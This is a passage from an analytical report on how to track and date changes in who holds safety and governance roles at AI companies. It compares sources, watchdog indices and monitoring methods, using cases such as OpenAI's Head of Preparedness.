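Job listings can also show where a company is expanding its safety staff. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) used Anthropic's listings to report in July that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This helps show Anthropic's priorities and capacity, but it doesn't bear on who holds a safety role, because Anthropic's policy gives analysts like these no defined power.

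Executives sometimes publish company news on personal accounts or websites. Altman used X to announce that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness. Amodei published his November 2026 essay on a personal website, and one of its main sections covers voluntary steps taken by Anthropic. Someone monitoring only the two companies' newsrooms could have missed both. An executive's post is as good as a press release for establishing what the company has announced, at least when the executive is plainly speaking for it. The post is less durable because its author can delete it, so a tracker should save a dated copy.

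### Comparing the developers

The table summarizes these results. "None known" in the last column means that no company announcement of a change is known, but the role may still have changed hands. The table omits the Head of Preparedness because company statements alone don't establish the dates for that post.

| Developer and safety role | Holder named | Where | Last confirmed | Changes the company announced |
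|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | News post about the policy | October 2024 | McCandlish to Kaplan, October 2024 |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ben Bernanke | News post about Bernanke | 2026 | Three arrivals and two exits since June 2025 |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation announcement | September 2026 | Christiano's arrival |
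| OpenAI: same committee, other members | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | List published by OpenAI | September 2024 | Arrivals in 2024; exits shown by a new list |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal (chair); no other members | Spokesperson's reply to a reporter | April 2025 | None known |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg (leader) | Company blog post | April 2025 | None known |
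| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (co-chairs) | Company blog post | April 2025 | None known |
| Amazon: head of model development, chief security officer, legal counsel | By office only | Framework | February 2025 | None known |
| Microsoft: executive officers for AI governance | By office only | Framework | February 2025 | None known |
| Meta: senior decision-makers | No | Framework | February 2025 | None known |
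| xAI: risk owners | No | Framework | 2025 | None known |

Companies disclose some exits from safety roles as well as appointments. Anthropic announced the exits of McCandlish, Bahl and Robinson, and OpenAI's new list made seven exits visible at once. The table suggests that companies announce exits when they also have an arrival or a reorganisation to announce. In every case here where a company disclosed that someone had left a safety role, the same statement also presented the successor or the new line-up.

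If that habit is general, company channels will miss vacancies more often than other changes. When a role-holder leaves and nobody is ready to take over, the company may not report the departure until it has a successor to announce. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two companies and a handful of statements, and the table wouldn't include an exit that nobody ever announced. Outsiders can check for such exits only when a company publishes a full list of members, as Anthropic did with Bernanke's appointment.

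The table also shows that companies name board members and trustees more readily than the staff who work on releases. The trustees and the Safety and Security Committee have the most recent confirmations. Those for the RSO and the Safety Advisory Group are much older, although someone who wants to know who is judging this year's models most needs current information about these two.

The absence of an announcement is better evidence of no change for some roles than for others. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would replace its RSO between October 2024 and December 2026, and an 80% chance that it would announce the change if it did. If a thorough search then finds no announcement, the chance that someone new holds the post falls to about 8%. For the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a change is more likely because the term is one year, and an announcement is less likely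 because OpenAI disclosed the last known holder only when asked. If the chance of a change is 70% and the chance that OpenAI would announce it is 10%, finding no announcement lowers the chance of a new chair only to about 68%. These figures are guesses, and the 80% rests on a single announced succession. But within any plausible range, finding no announcement is decent evidence that Kaplan is still RSO and very weak evidence about who chairs the advisory group.

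Silence from Meta and xAI is even less informative, because there is no initial name to compare a later one with. Asking the company directly is worthwhile in all these cases. OpenAI answered in April 2025, and a dated reply would be better evidence than another search of the company's website.

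## Dating an unannounced change from press reports and professional profiles

At least three people have been OpenAI's Head of Preparedness since 2023. OpenAI announced the first and latest appointments. The public learned of the changes in between from a leak, a LinkedIn post and a spokesperson's answer to a reporter, so the role is a good example for learning how to date an unannounced change.

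The result to aim for is a disclosure lag, the time from the day a change takes effect to the day the public can first learn of it. Sources seldom give both days exactly, so the lag is usually a range:

- shortest lag = earliest possible public date − latest possible effective date
- longest lag = latest possible public date − earliest possible effective date

A negative lag means the news came out before the effective date, which is the day the duty moved. People often use another date instead, such as the day staff heard about the change, the person's last day at the company or the day the person edited a profile, and any of these can be weeks off.

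A researcher first finds the earliest report, which may not be the best known, and converts its expressions of time ("last week", "three weeks ago") into calendar dates using an event in the same text whose date is certain. The researcher then looks for a second account that doesn't derive from the first, and then for anything the company said. If the accounts still disagree, the estimated date range should stay wide.

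### Mądry's reassignment in July 2024

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, with MIT professor Aleksander Mądry as its head. In July 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had moved him to another job in its research organisation and had told staff "last week". Its reporter had spoken to a person who saw the internal announcement.

Even without the article's publication date, "last week" means the story ran between one and 13 days after staff were told. The one-day case is staff hearing on a Sunday and the story running on the Monday. The story ran on Tuesday, July 23, 2024, so if OpenAI told staff on a working day, it did so between July 15 and July 19, four to eight days earlier.

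*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, which the newsletter Obsolete published the next year, provides a second clue. It places the move just days before a group of US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company. Their letter is dated July 22, which is consistent with the first clue. Both clues concern when OpenAI made or announced the decision, and Mądry may have handed over the work a little earlier or later, so this date should be recorded as "staff told".

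OpenAI told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. The person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. Mądry left the post in both accounts, so a tracker can record the change without deciding which description of the new job is right.

#### Who took over from Mądry

Later articles disagree about who led preparedness after Mądry. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, calls Mądry the "previous" head and mentions no successor. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, oversaw preparedness after him. Obsolete, citing The Information, reports that Candela took over in July 2024 and that Tejal Patwardhan began managing day-to-day operations.

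Candela held the post of Head of Preparedness. His LinkedIn profile later described him as "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI", and when a reporter asked OpenAI about his exit, the spokesperson didn't dispute that he had held the job. The other people named probably worked above and below him. Weng ran OpenAI's safety systems organisation, where the company later placed the Head of Preparedness, so Weng may have overseen preparedness as Candela's superior. Patwardhan managed the team's daily work, which doesn't require the title.

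Rogelberg's article omits Candela, so a reader could take Mądry for the last Head of Preparedness and conclude that OpenAI had gone 17 months without one when it advertised the post in December 2025. Candela had left about nine months before the advertisement.

### Candela's exit in spring 2025

In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he was "an intern" and that three weeks earlier he had joined an OpenAI team working on healthcare applications of AI. The passage that Obsolete quotes doesn't mention preparedness. The word "Former" in his profile showed that he was no longer Head of Preparedness, but not when he had left the role. A reader needed both the LinkedIn post and the profile to learn that he had left and roughly on what day.

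Obsolete reported that Candela had posted "yesterday". The article can be dated to April 15, 2025, because it says that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 "just yesterday" (April 14) and had published the second version of the Preparedness Framework that day (April 15). So Candela posted on April 14, and three weeks before that was March 24. People round to whole weeks, so allowing three days either way puts the change between March 21 and March 27, and the lag between the change and the post at 18 to 24 days.

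OpenAI didn't announce the exit, but it answered questions about it the next day. A spokesperson said that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", though he was now focused on other work. The company had recently restructured its safety organisation, putting "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group and spreading the rest of the preparedness work over several teams.

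This reply reveals another change, with a longer lag. According to the spokesperson, Sandhini Agarwal had by then led the advisory group for two months and was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. If OpenAI moved governance to the group when Agarwal took over, it did so around February 15, some five weeks before Candela became an intern. The public first heard on April 15, about 59 days later, or 45 to 75 days if "two months" could mean anything from one and a half to two and a half. That timing is an assumption, because the spokesperson dated Agarwal's leadership but described the restructuring only as recent. Still, the more important duty may well have moved before Candela did, and a tracker who dated only his exit would miss this.

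Reports also differ on where Candela went. SiliconANGLE wrote in December 2025 that he had moved "earlier this year" to lead recruiting, which left preparedness without a permanent head. He almost certainly took the recruiting job after his healthcare internship, because in April both he and OpenAI described his work as something other than recruiting, and he had just written about his pleasure at getting away from management. SiliconANGLE treated two moves as one, and anyone who used his start date in recruiting as the date he left preparedness would calculate a lag that is too short or even negative.

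### The advertisement and the next appointment

Altman announced on December 27, 2025, that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness, but OpenAI may have earlier decided to fill the post or put the listing online.

Even simple facts changed as the news spread. SiliconANGLE gave the salary as $550,000, while Rogelberg gave it as $555,000 under a headline that said $550,000. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that $555,000 was the top of a range. Dates get rounded in the same way, which matters more here than a $5,000 error in a salary.

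On Tuesday, February 3, 2026, Altman announced on X that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would fill the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro also posted about the appointment, writing of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from the technology.

The company's chief executive disclosed this promptly, but the exact lag is unknown because neither man is reported to have given a start date. If Scandinaro started the following week, the disclosure came before the change. The Next Web later wrote that he held the role for "around five months" before the end of July, but counting from February 3 gives almost six. He may have started in late February, or the journalist may have rounded down.

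The latest change was part of the disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team, which the Financial Times dated to the end of July. According to the same report, Scandinaro would now work on the implications of self-improving AI. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated August 16, so the news was public by then. If "the end of July" means the last week of the month, the news came out at most 22 days after the change. In its denial of August 18, OpenAI did not address whether Scandinaro was still Head of Preparedness, or whether anyone was.

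| Change | Took effect | First public | How the public learned | What OpenAI said | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry becomes head | By October 2023 | October 2023 | Company announcement | Named him as head | Unknown |
| Mądry leaves, Candela takes over | July 15–19, 2024 (staff told) | July 23, 2024 | Press report based on a leak | Told staff Mądry would have a "bigger role" in research | 4 to 8 |
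| Governance moves to the Safety Advisory Group | About February 15, 2025 | April 15, 2025 | Spokesperson's reply to a reporter | Described the restructuring when asked | 45 to 75 |
| Candela leaves | March 21–27, 2025 | April 14, 2025 | His LinkedIn post and profile | Discussed it the next day when asked | 18 to 24 |
| Scandinaro becomes head | Around February 2026 | February 3, 2026 | Altman's post on X | Called him the best candidate | Unknown, possibly negative |
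| Scandinaro moves to narrower work | Last week of July 2026 | By August 16, 2026 | Press report | Denied disbanding the team | 22 at most |

### Vacancy or change of role

About 316 days passed between Candela's exit and the announcement of Scandinaro's appointment. The post was vacant for all of that time only if it still existed.

The continued use of the title supports the view that the role was vacant. OpenAI had a Head of Preparedness in March 2025, advertised for one in December and announced one in February, and nobody is known to have held the title in between. SiliconANGLE's statement that the role lacked a "dedicated permanent head" also implies that there was a role to fill. The wording allows for an acting head, but no public source names one.

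On the other reading, OpenAI abolished the post in early 2025 and created a different one with the same name at the end of the year. Its spokesperson's account in April 2025 roughly fits this reading. The spokesperson described a new structure, in which governance had gone to the Safety Advisory Group and the technical work to several teams, and didn't suggest that OpenAI was looking for a successor. The framework published that day doesn't mention the post in its appendix on decision-making.

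The duties in the December listing fit neither reading perfectly. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the new head would set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards. In April, OpenAI had said that decisions about safeguards were Agarwal's to make. OpenAI may have returned some authority to the Head of Preparedness, or the listing may have overstated the authority of an advisory job, as listings often do.

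A change of role seems a better entry than a vacancy for the period up to December. OpenAI's description at the time supports this, while the case for a vacancy in September 2025, for example, depends on a listing the company published three months later. The post clearly existed again from December 27 and was probably vacant until Scandinaro arrived, at least 38 days later if he started no earlier than the announcement. An archived listing from the middle of 2025, or a statement by OpenAI that someone was acting head, would change this assessment.

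Critics and OpenAI can both make true statements that mislead. If a critic says that OpenAI went more than ten months without a Head of Preparedness, listeners will imagine that nobody did the work. OpenAI can say that the work continued throughout without saying who was responsible for it as a whole.

It is just as unclear who, if anyone, has led the team since the end of July 2026. If OpenAI's denial is right, the team may still have a head, possibly Scandinaro. The entry for December 2026 should therefore read "Scandinaro until July 2026, then unknown" and should not list the post as vacant.

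### Heidecke's exit and the July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems, a post the company's framework presumably includes. Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke had told staff "this week" that he was leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* dates the Wired report to a Friday, which was July 10, 2026.

Zeff had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Under the new arrangement, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would become interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese.

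Jain replaced Heidecke as head of safety systems, at least for the time being, and the safety teams also got a new reporting line. Mark Chen said the reporting line changed because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. TNW notes the objection that a safety team under a research lead has less power to delay a product, and counts this as OpenAI's second such move in less than two years.

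#### The executive who was leaving on July 24

A day before Wired's report, a Taiwanese trade paper published what looks like the same story. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, wrote that one of OpenAI's "top safety and policy executives" would leave on July 24. That date could be read as Heidecke's last day.

The executive was almost certainly Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦盛, 2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper, reports that Achiam announced on social media that he would leave on the 24th of the month. It also describes his work with OpenAI's head of global affairs on government regulation, which explains "policy" in Chang's description. Heidecke's exit, by contrast, was news when Wired reported it on the Friday. The accounts of Achiam's departure don't fully match, since Chang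 attributes the news to OpenAI and The Paper attributes it to Achiam, but the company could easily have confirmed it to reporters.

Gizmodo distinguishes between the two men and dates Achiam's resignation to four days before its article on Heidecke. A tracker who confused them would have recorded Achiam's last day as Heidecke's.

Time zones can also shift these dates by a day. The Paper dates Achiam's post to July 8, but its article appeared at 12:17 that day in China, when it was still the evening of July 7 in San Francisco. Chang's July 9 article likewise went online on the afternoon of July 8 in California. A one-day difference matters more when the lag is two days than when it is two months.

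Achiam's departure has a negative lag because he announced it 17 days ahead, by California time. That gave anyone who cared about his work over two weeks to ask who would take it on. His post had no known framework duty, so his departure shows how to calculate the lag but is not an example of a change in a safety role.

#### The lag for Heidecke's post

Heidecke's own last day is uncertain. aidatumpoint's Substack newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* says he left "at the end of July" but cites no source. The date is plausible, but the writer might have confused Heidecke with Achiam, and no other known report gives a last day. Fortune (2026) places Heidecke's exit in early July, when the news came out. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* indicates that he had left by mid-August.

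If Heidecke did leave on July 31, the public knew 21 days beforehand. That would be the lag for his departure from the company, but the lag for the safety role depends on when Jain took over. According to Zeff, Mark Chen wrote that the teams would "now" report to Glaese, which suggests an immediate change. If that change took effect on a working day in the week of Wired's report, the lag was between zero and four days. It would be longer if the reorganisation had begun earlier, which Zeff might imply by writing that Heidecke's exit "follows" it. It would be negative if Heidecke kept his duties until he left. It is reasonable to record the lag as "about zero, possibly negative" and keep the 21 days in a note.

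It is also unclear whether Jain's appointment is still interim. In July, TNW reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. In August, OpenAI's spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without "interim" or "systems". OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have used a shorter title. Until OpenAI clarifies this, the entry should remain "interim, last confirmed July 2026".

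Axios reports that Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in July. It describes Agarwal as having led AI safety teams and doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The departure doesn't prove that the group lost its chair, because Agarwal's one-year term may have ended in early 2026, but it does mean that Agarwal no longer chairs the group as an employee. If OpenAI had renewed the term, the head of safety systems, the chair of the advisory group and quite possibly the Head of Preparedness all changed within about a month, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI announced none of these changes on its own initiative.

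### How far to trust each kind of source

For a first guess at which source to believe, the following order works fairly well, from strongest to weakest.

1. A statement by the company on the record. OpenAI can't easily disown what its executives and spokespeople tell reporters. But companies choose what to answer. Mark Chen's statement to Wired thanked Heidecke and gave no last day, and OpenAI's denial in August dealt with whether a team existed, not with who led it.
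2. An internal memo that a reporter has seen. Staff need to know whom they report to, so memos tend to be good on reporting lines and interim appointments. Outsiders see only what the reporter quotes or summarises, and a memo describes a plan that the company may alter a week later.
3. The person's own post. Hardly anyone knows better than Candela when he changed jobs. People also round, joke and leave things out, and a program that collected job titles from LinkedIn might have recorded a senior executive as an intern.
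4. A named source outside the company. A name makes a source accountable, but the source also has to be in a position to know. Jan Leike, who used to lead a safety team at OpenAI, criticised the company by name in the Financial Times' report on the preparedness team. He had left two years earlier, so his comment is evidence of what an informed critic thinks and not of when the team's duties moved.
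5. A change to a professional profile. This is good evidence that someone has held a post and poor evidence of when.
6. An unnamed source. Readers can't judge the motives of an unnamed person or ask a follow-up question.

A source's direct knowledge can matter more than whether the source is named. The Information's unnamed source had read OpenAI's announcement about Mądry, so the source's account of the facts of the move is nearly as good as a memo. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". This may be true, but it is an opinion about power inside the company that outsiders cannot check.

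Profiles need care because a saved copy can look like firmer evidence than it is. Suppose a profile has the title "Head of Preparedness" in a copy from March 1 and "Former Head of Preparedness" in a copy from May 1. The person edited the profile between those dates and had presumably left the post by May 1. The March copy doesn't show that the person still held the post in March, because people often leave an old title up for weeks or months after a move. The two copies therefore give a latest date for the change but no earliest date. A tracker can set an earliest date only with evidence of something the person did in the role, such as signing a report, or a dated statement by a colleague. Profiles also provide background, and Tang used one to establish that Scandinaro had been on a safety team at Anthropic.

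Job titles can mislead in every kind of source, so it is safer to match people by name and duty. Within a few days in July 2026, headlines used "safety chief" for both Achiam and Heidecke, who had quite different jobs.

#### Counting origins instead of articles

Many articles about a change may rely on a single report. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* attributes its facts to Wired, so it adds no independent support for them. It is still a better copy than several others because readers can trace the facts to their source.

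Some copies introduced errors. In the summary line of Chen's Engadget article, an executive in charge of both research and safety replaces the head of safety role. Wired had reported that the post would continue under Jain, so someone who read only Engadget's summary would have recorded the role as abolished. Mark Chen made some remarks in a statement to Wired, but TNW placed them in his note to employees. This error turns a public statement by the company into a leak, so a tracker checking whether OpenAI had said anything publicly would get the wrong answer.

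Heidecke and Achiam announced their exits a month before the chief revenue officer's exit, but a hurried reader of Axios's August article could conclude that they left in the same week. Axios wrote that the chief revenue officer's exit came in the same week that Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, announced his departure, "along with the head of ethics, head of safety and chief futurist". The end of the article makes the earlier timing clearer.

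Corrections also often fail to reach copies and summaries of the original report. The OECD entry from August 16 has an AI-generated summary that presents the end of the preparedness team as a fact. OpenAI disputed this two days later. The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Copies of the article made before August 18 would not show that its central claim was in dispute.

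Lists of departures can also miss people who leave a safety role but stay at the company. Gizmodo published a timeline of safety leaders who had left OpenAI since May 2024, and acknowledged that it might be missing details. It omits Mądry and Candela, who gave up the post of Head of Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI.

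## How watchdogs and trackers follow safety role-holders

No outside organisation appears to publish a running list of who holds each safety role at each AI developer. The best-known trackers record what developers have promised, what they have done, and when they reworded a promise. Some also assess whether a suitable post exists, but a developer can score well on this even if the post has been empty for months.

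Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what companies were doing about safety. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The evaluator METR compares the frameworks' contents.

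| Tracker | Anything about role-holders? | Scoring | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | None known; it scored companies' actions | Percentages | September 2025; no longer maintained |
| Watchtower (The Midas Project) | None known; it follows policies | None known | Apparently still active |
| AI Safety Index (FLI) | Describes posts under "risk governance" | Letter grades from outside experts | July 2026; appears twice a year |
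| SaferAI's ratings | One criterion on having an executive risk officer | 0% to 100% | July 2026; roughly yearly |
| Common Elements (METR) | "Accountability" is one of nine elements | Present or absent | December 2025; four versions since August 2024 |

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025 and wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. His forum profile now lists it as previous work. AI Lab Watch's scores can't reflect any changes OpenAI made to its safety roles in 2026, so anyone who quotes them should give their date.

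The Midas Project has also published material about named people. In June 2025, it and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of concerns about OpenAI under four headings: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that the files raise questions about some of the company's leaders and its commitment to safety. The collection was compiled by critics and does not serve as a register of posts. A copy of its front page gives June 18, 2025 as the date of both publication and last update, so it does not cover later changes.

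### What the indices measure

SaferAI comes closest to scoring a safety role directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Two smaller developers, G42 and Cohere, scored 25% for partial equivalents, and the other nine companies scored 0%.

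The criterion has little effect on a company's total. Future of Life Institute (2025) published SaferAI's weights in a score sheet. Risk governance makes up 25% of the total, a group of criteria called "advisory and challenge" makes up 20% of that, and the risk officer makes up 17% of the group:

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.0085, or just under 1% of the total.

On those weights, Anthropic's 75% contributed about 0.6 percentage points to its overall score of 34%. Abolishing the RSO post would have lowered the overall score by roughly that much, and perhaps a little more, since the RSO also appears in the evidence for other criteria. Replacing the RSO or leaving the post empty for a year would not have changed the score, because the researchers rated only the text of each framework.

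Stelling and colleagues had decent reasons for that limit. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents, which could favour companies that publish a lot. A system card also records what a company did once, while a framework is a standing commitment. They acknowledge that a company may not follow through on what it has written, and disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

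The Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves more room for judgement in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, deciding how much each indicator should count, and FLI averaged the grades. An expert who knew that a safety post was vacant could mark a company down for it. But FLI's evidence sheet on risk governance describes the RSO's duties in detail without naming the holder, so experts would have had to learn of a vacancy elsewhere.

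FLI also surveys companies, but misses opportunities to learn who holds safety roles. In one question, it asks for the name, mission and approximate size of each technical safety team, but not for its leader. In another, it lists "a named incident commander" among the emergency plan features that companies can tick, but doesn't ask for the commander's name.

OpenAI volunteered two names anyway, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment. FLI sent the survey on April 20 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so OpenAI's answer confirms that Heidecke held the role that spring. News of his exit came out in the same month as the index, so the confirmation was out of date almost immediately. If FLI asked who leads each team and since when, it would get a new confirmation twice a year from every company that answered. Five of the nine companies answered this time: Anthropic,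 Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

The indices are better at detecting changes in the roles themselves. In 2025, Meta's framework referred only to senior decision-makers, and SaferAI scored it 0% for having a risk officer. FLI's 2026 evidence sheet shows that Meta's new framework, dated April 7, 2026, lets the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approve a model for deployment. Outsiders can at least look up who the chief AI officer is.

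The sheet also suggests that an older entry for Google DeepMind needs checking. FLI's only source for the company's safety councils is version 2.0 of the company's framework. Under version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, decisions go to "the appropriate governance function", and FLI found no role explicitly identified as the decision-maker. The councils may still do the same work, but their leaders' names, last confirmed in April 2025, no longer show who decides.

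METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is too coarse for tracking who holds safety roles. It defines "accountability" as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which METR found in all twelve frameworks. A company with a designated officer therefore gets the same entry as one that mentions unnamed executives. METR doesn't present the comparison as a ranking, and its long quotations from the frameworks make the relevant passages quick to find.

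### How page-change monitoring works

A monitoring program visits a web page at regular intervals and stores a copy each time. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that follows companies' policies and terms of use, does this daily. It also computes a hash of each copy, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if even one letter of the text does. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether anything has changed. If something has, the program compares the new text with the old and marks what the company added or deleted. Someone then has to judge whether the edit matters, since most edits to web pages don't.

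Norfield, the imaginary developer, has a framework that requires a Model Risk Officer to approve every release. If Norfield rewrites that sentence so that the officer only advises the head of product, a daily monitor will catch the edit even if the company doesn't announce it. If Hill hands the post to Dunn, the text stays the same, so the two copies have identical hashes and the monitor reports no change. That report is correct because the framework never named the officer, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the same person still applies the policy.

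In October 2024, a monitor watching only policy documents would have caught version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, including the Responsible Scaling Officer's wider duties, but missed the handover from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, which was in a news post. METR's *Published company policies* lists all nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Comparing them shows how the job has changed since 2023, but not who has held it.

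The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that AI companies write the standards on which they are graded. They also decide whether those standards name the people who hold safety roles. If a developer leaves the role-holder's name out of its framework, for whatever reason, a monitor that tracks the framework's text can't detect when the holder changes.

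Monitors can still help if they watch pages that do name people, such as leadership pages, lists of directors and trustees, news indexes and executives' personal sites. As with saved profiles, the stored copies show when the page was edited, not when the duty changed hands. A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing if a company moves a document to a new address or uses a viewer that the program can't read. When Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, a reader complained that it was hard to download or copy, and found that the portal loaded it with a script. A basic monitor might have saved a nearly empty page every day without reporting a problem.

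A database of people is better suited to following role-holders than a scorecard or a text monitor. AI Watch, which one person began building in October 2017, has tables of people, organisations and positions. Its maintainer notes that there is no single place to look for additions, so the data depends on someone continuing to search. A user would still have to find out which positions carry a duty under a framework.

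### How counting rules change the result

Counts of departures depend heavily on who does the counting and how, even though they look more objective than grades. Keenable, a service that generates reports from web searches, has three lists of researchers who moved between AI developers from January 2025 to late August 2026. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) has 21 moves, *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) has 33, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) has 51. Keenable warns that it doesn't review these reports and that they may contain errors, so they are useful here only as an illustration of method.

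Their rules differ in several ways:

- The list of 21 keeps moves whose month is unknown. Its heading gives the number of developers as eight, but its rows name only six.
- The list of 33 covers five developers. It leaves out nontechnical executives, rejected offers and anyone whose destination is unknown.
- The list of 51 covers researchers, research engineers, research leaders and technical founders. It leaves out internal reorganisations and people who didn't go to another leading developer, as far as anyone has reported.

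These rules can't explain the whole gap. The list of 33 moves covers fewer developers than the list of 21, which suggests a more thorough search. The shortest list has seven people going from OpenAI to Meta, while the longest has 13. The shortest also has only one move each for Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, while the longest has two for each.

The main finding also differs between lists. In the longest, Meta was the top destination, with about half of all moves. In the shortest, eight people joined OpenAI and seven joined Meta. Journalists who each relied on a different list could write confident stories with opposite conclusions about which company was winning.

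None of the three lists is much use for following safety roles. Of the 21 people on the shortest list, only Dylan Scandinaro is known to have moved into a safety role, as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the same post in March 2025, within the period, but he stayed at OpenAI, so he did not move between developers. Heidecke's exit would count only if he had joined another developer on the list.

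Different rules would also give different totals for OpenAI in July 2026. Counting people with safety-related jobs who left or announced that they were leaving gives three (Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Joshua Achiam). Counting safety posts that changed or may have changed gives two (the head of safety systems and the Head of Preparedness). Counting people known to have moved from a safety role to a rival gives zero. Each total is defensible if the person counting explains the rule, including at least the period, companies and jobs covered, and how it treats internal moves and people whose destination is unknown.

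#### The 2024 estimate of OpenAI's losses

The most widely quoted count of this kind came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nearly half had left (about 14 of 30, or 47%).

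Both headcounts are approximate, though, and so low that small errors matter. The loss would be 36% if 18 of 28 people remained, but 56% if 14 of 32 did.

It is also hard to work out who was in the group. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team together. That leaves about four unnamed, or fewer if Kokotajlo counted himself. Outsiders can date some exits well. For example, Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, reported that Leike was leaving within hours of Sutskever. Goldman gives no dates for most of the others, and nobody outside the company can check the figure of 30 without a list of names.

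The count also depends on how one treats people who stayed at the company. Kokotajlo said that after OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, some members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. They would be losses in a count of that team's members but not in a count of people still doing safety research. Goldman doesn't mention new hires either, so the estimate is best read as the share of an earlier group that had left, not as the net decline in safety staffing.

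Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, but he was also one of the few people who knew the staff well enough to make an estimate. A company spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but Goldman quotes no competing figure from the company. The estimate is reasonable evidence of a large loss of expertise in 2024, but very weak evidence about safety roles, because most of the 30 were researchers with no known duty under a framework.

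A count of departures also can't show why people left. Kokotajlo thought his former colleagues were "individually giving up", while an unnamed source told Axios that some people saw the executive departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026 as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Each explanation could be true of some of the people who left.

#### What profile data can measure

Researchers can use professional profiles to measure retention without relying on an insider. They collect the profiles of everyone who joined a company in a given year and calculate what share still list it as their employer two years later. This could give a reasonably accurate picture of a whole company with thousands of staff. Press reports are a poor substitute. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, for example, describes a series of prominent moves in 2026 but gives no retention rates.

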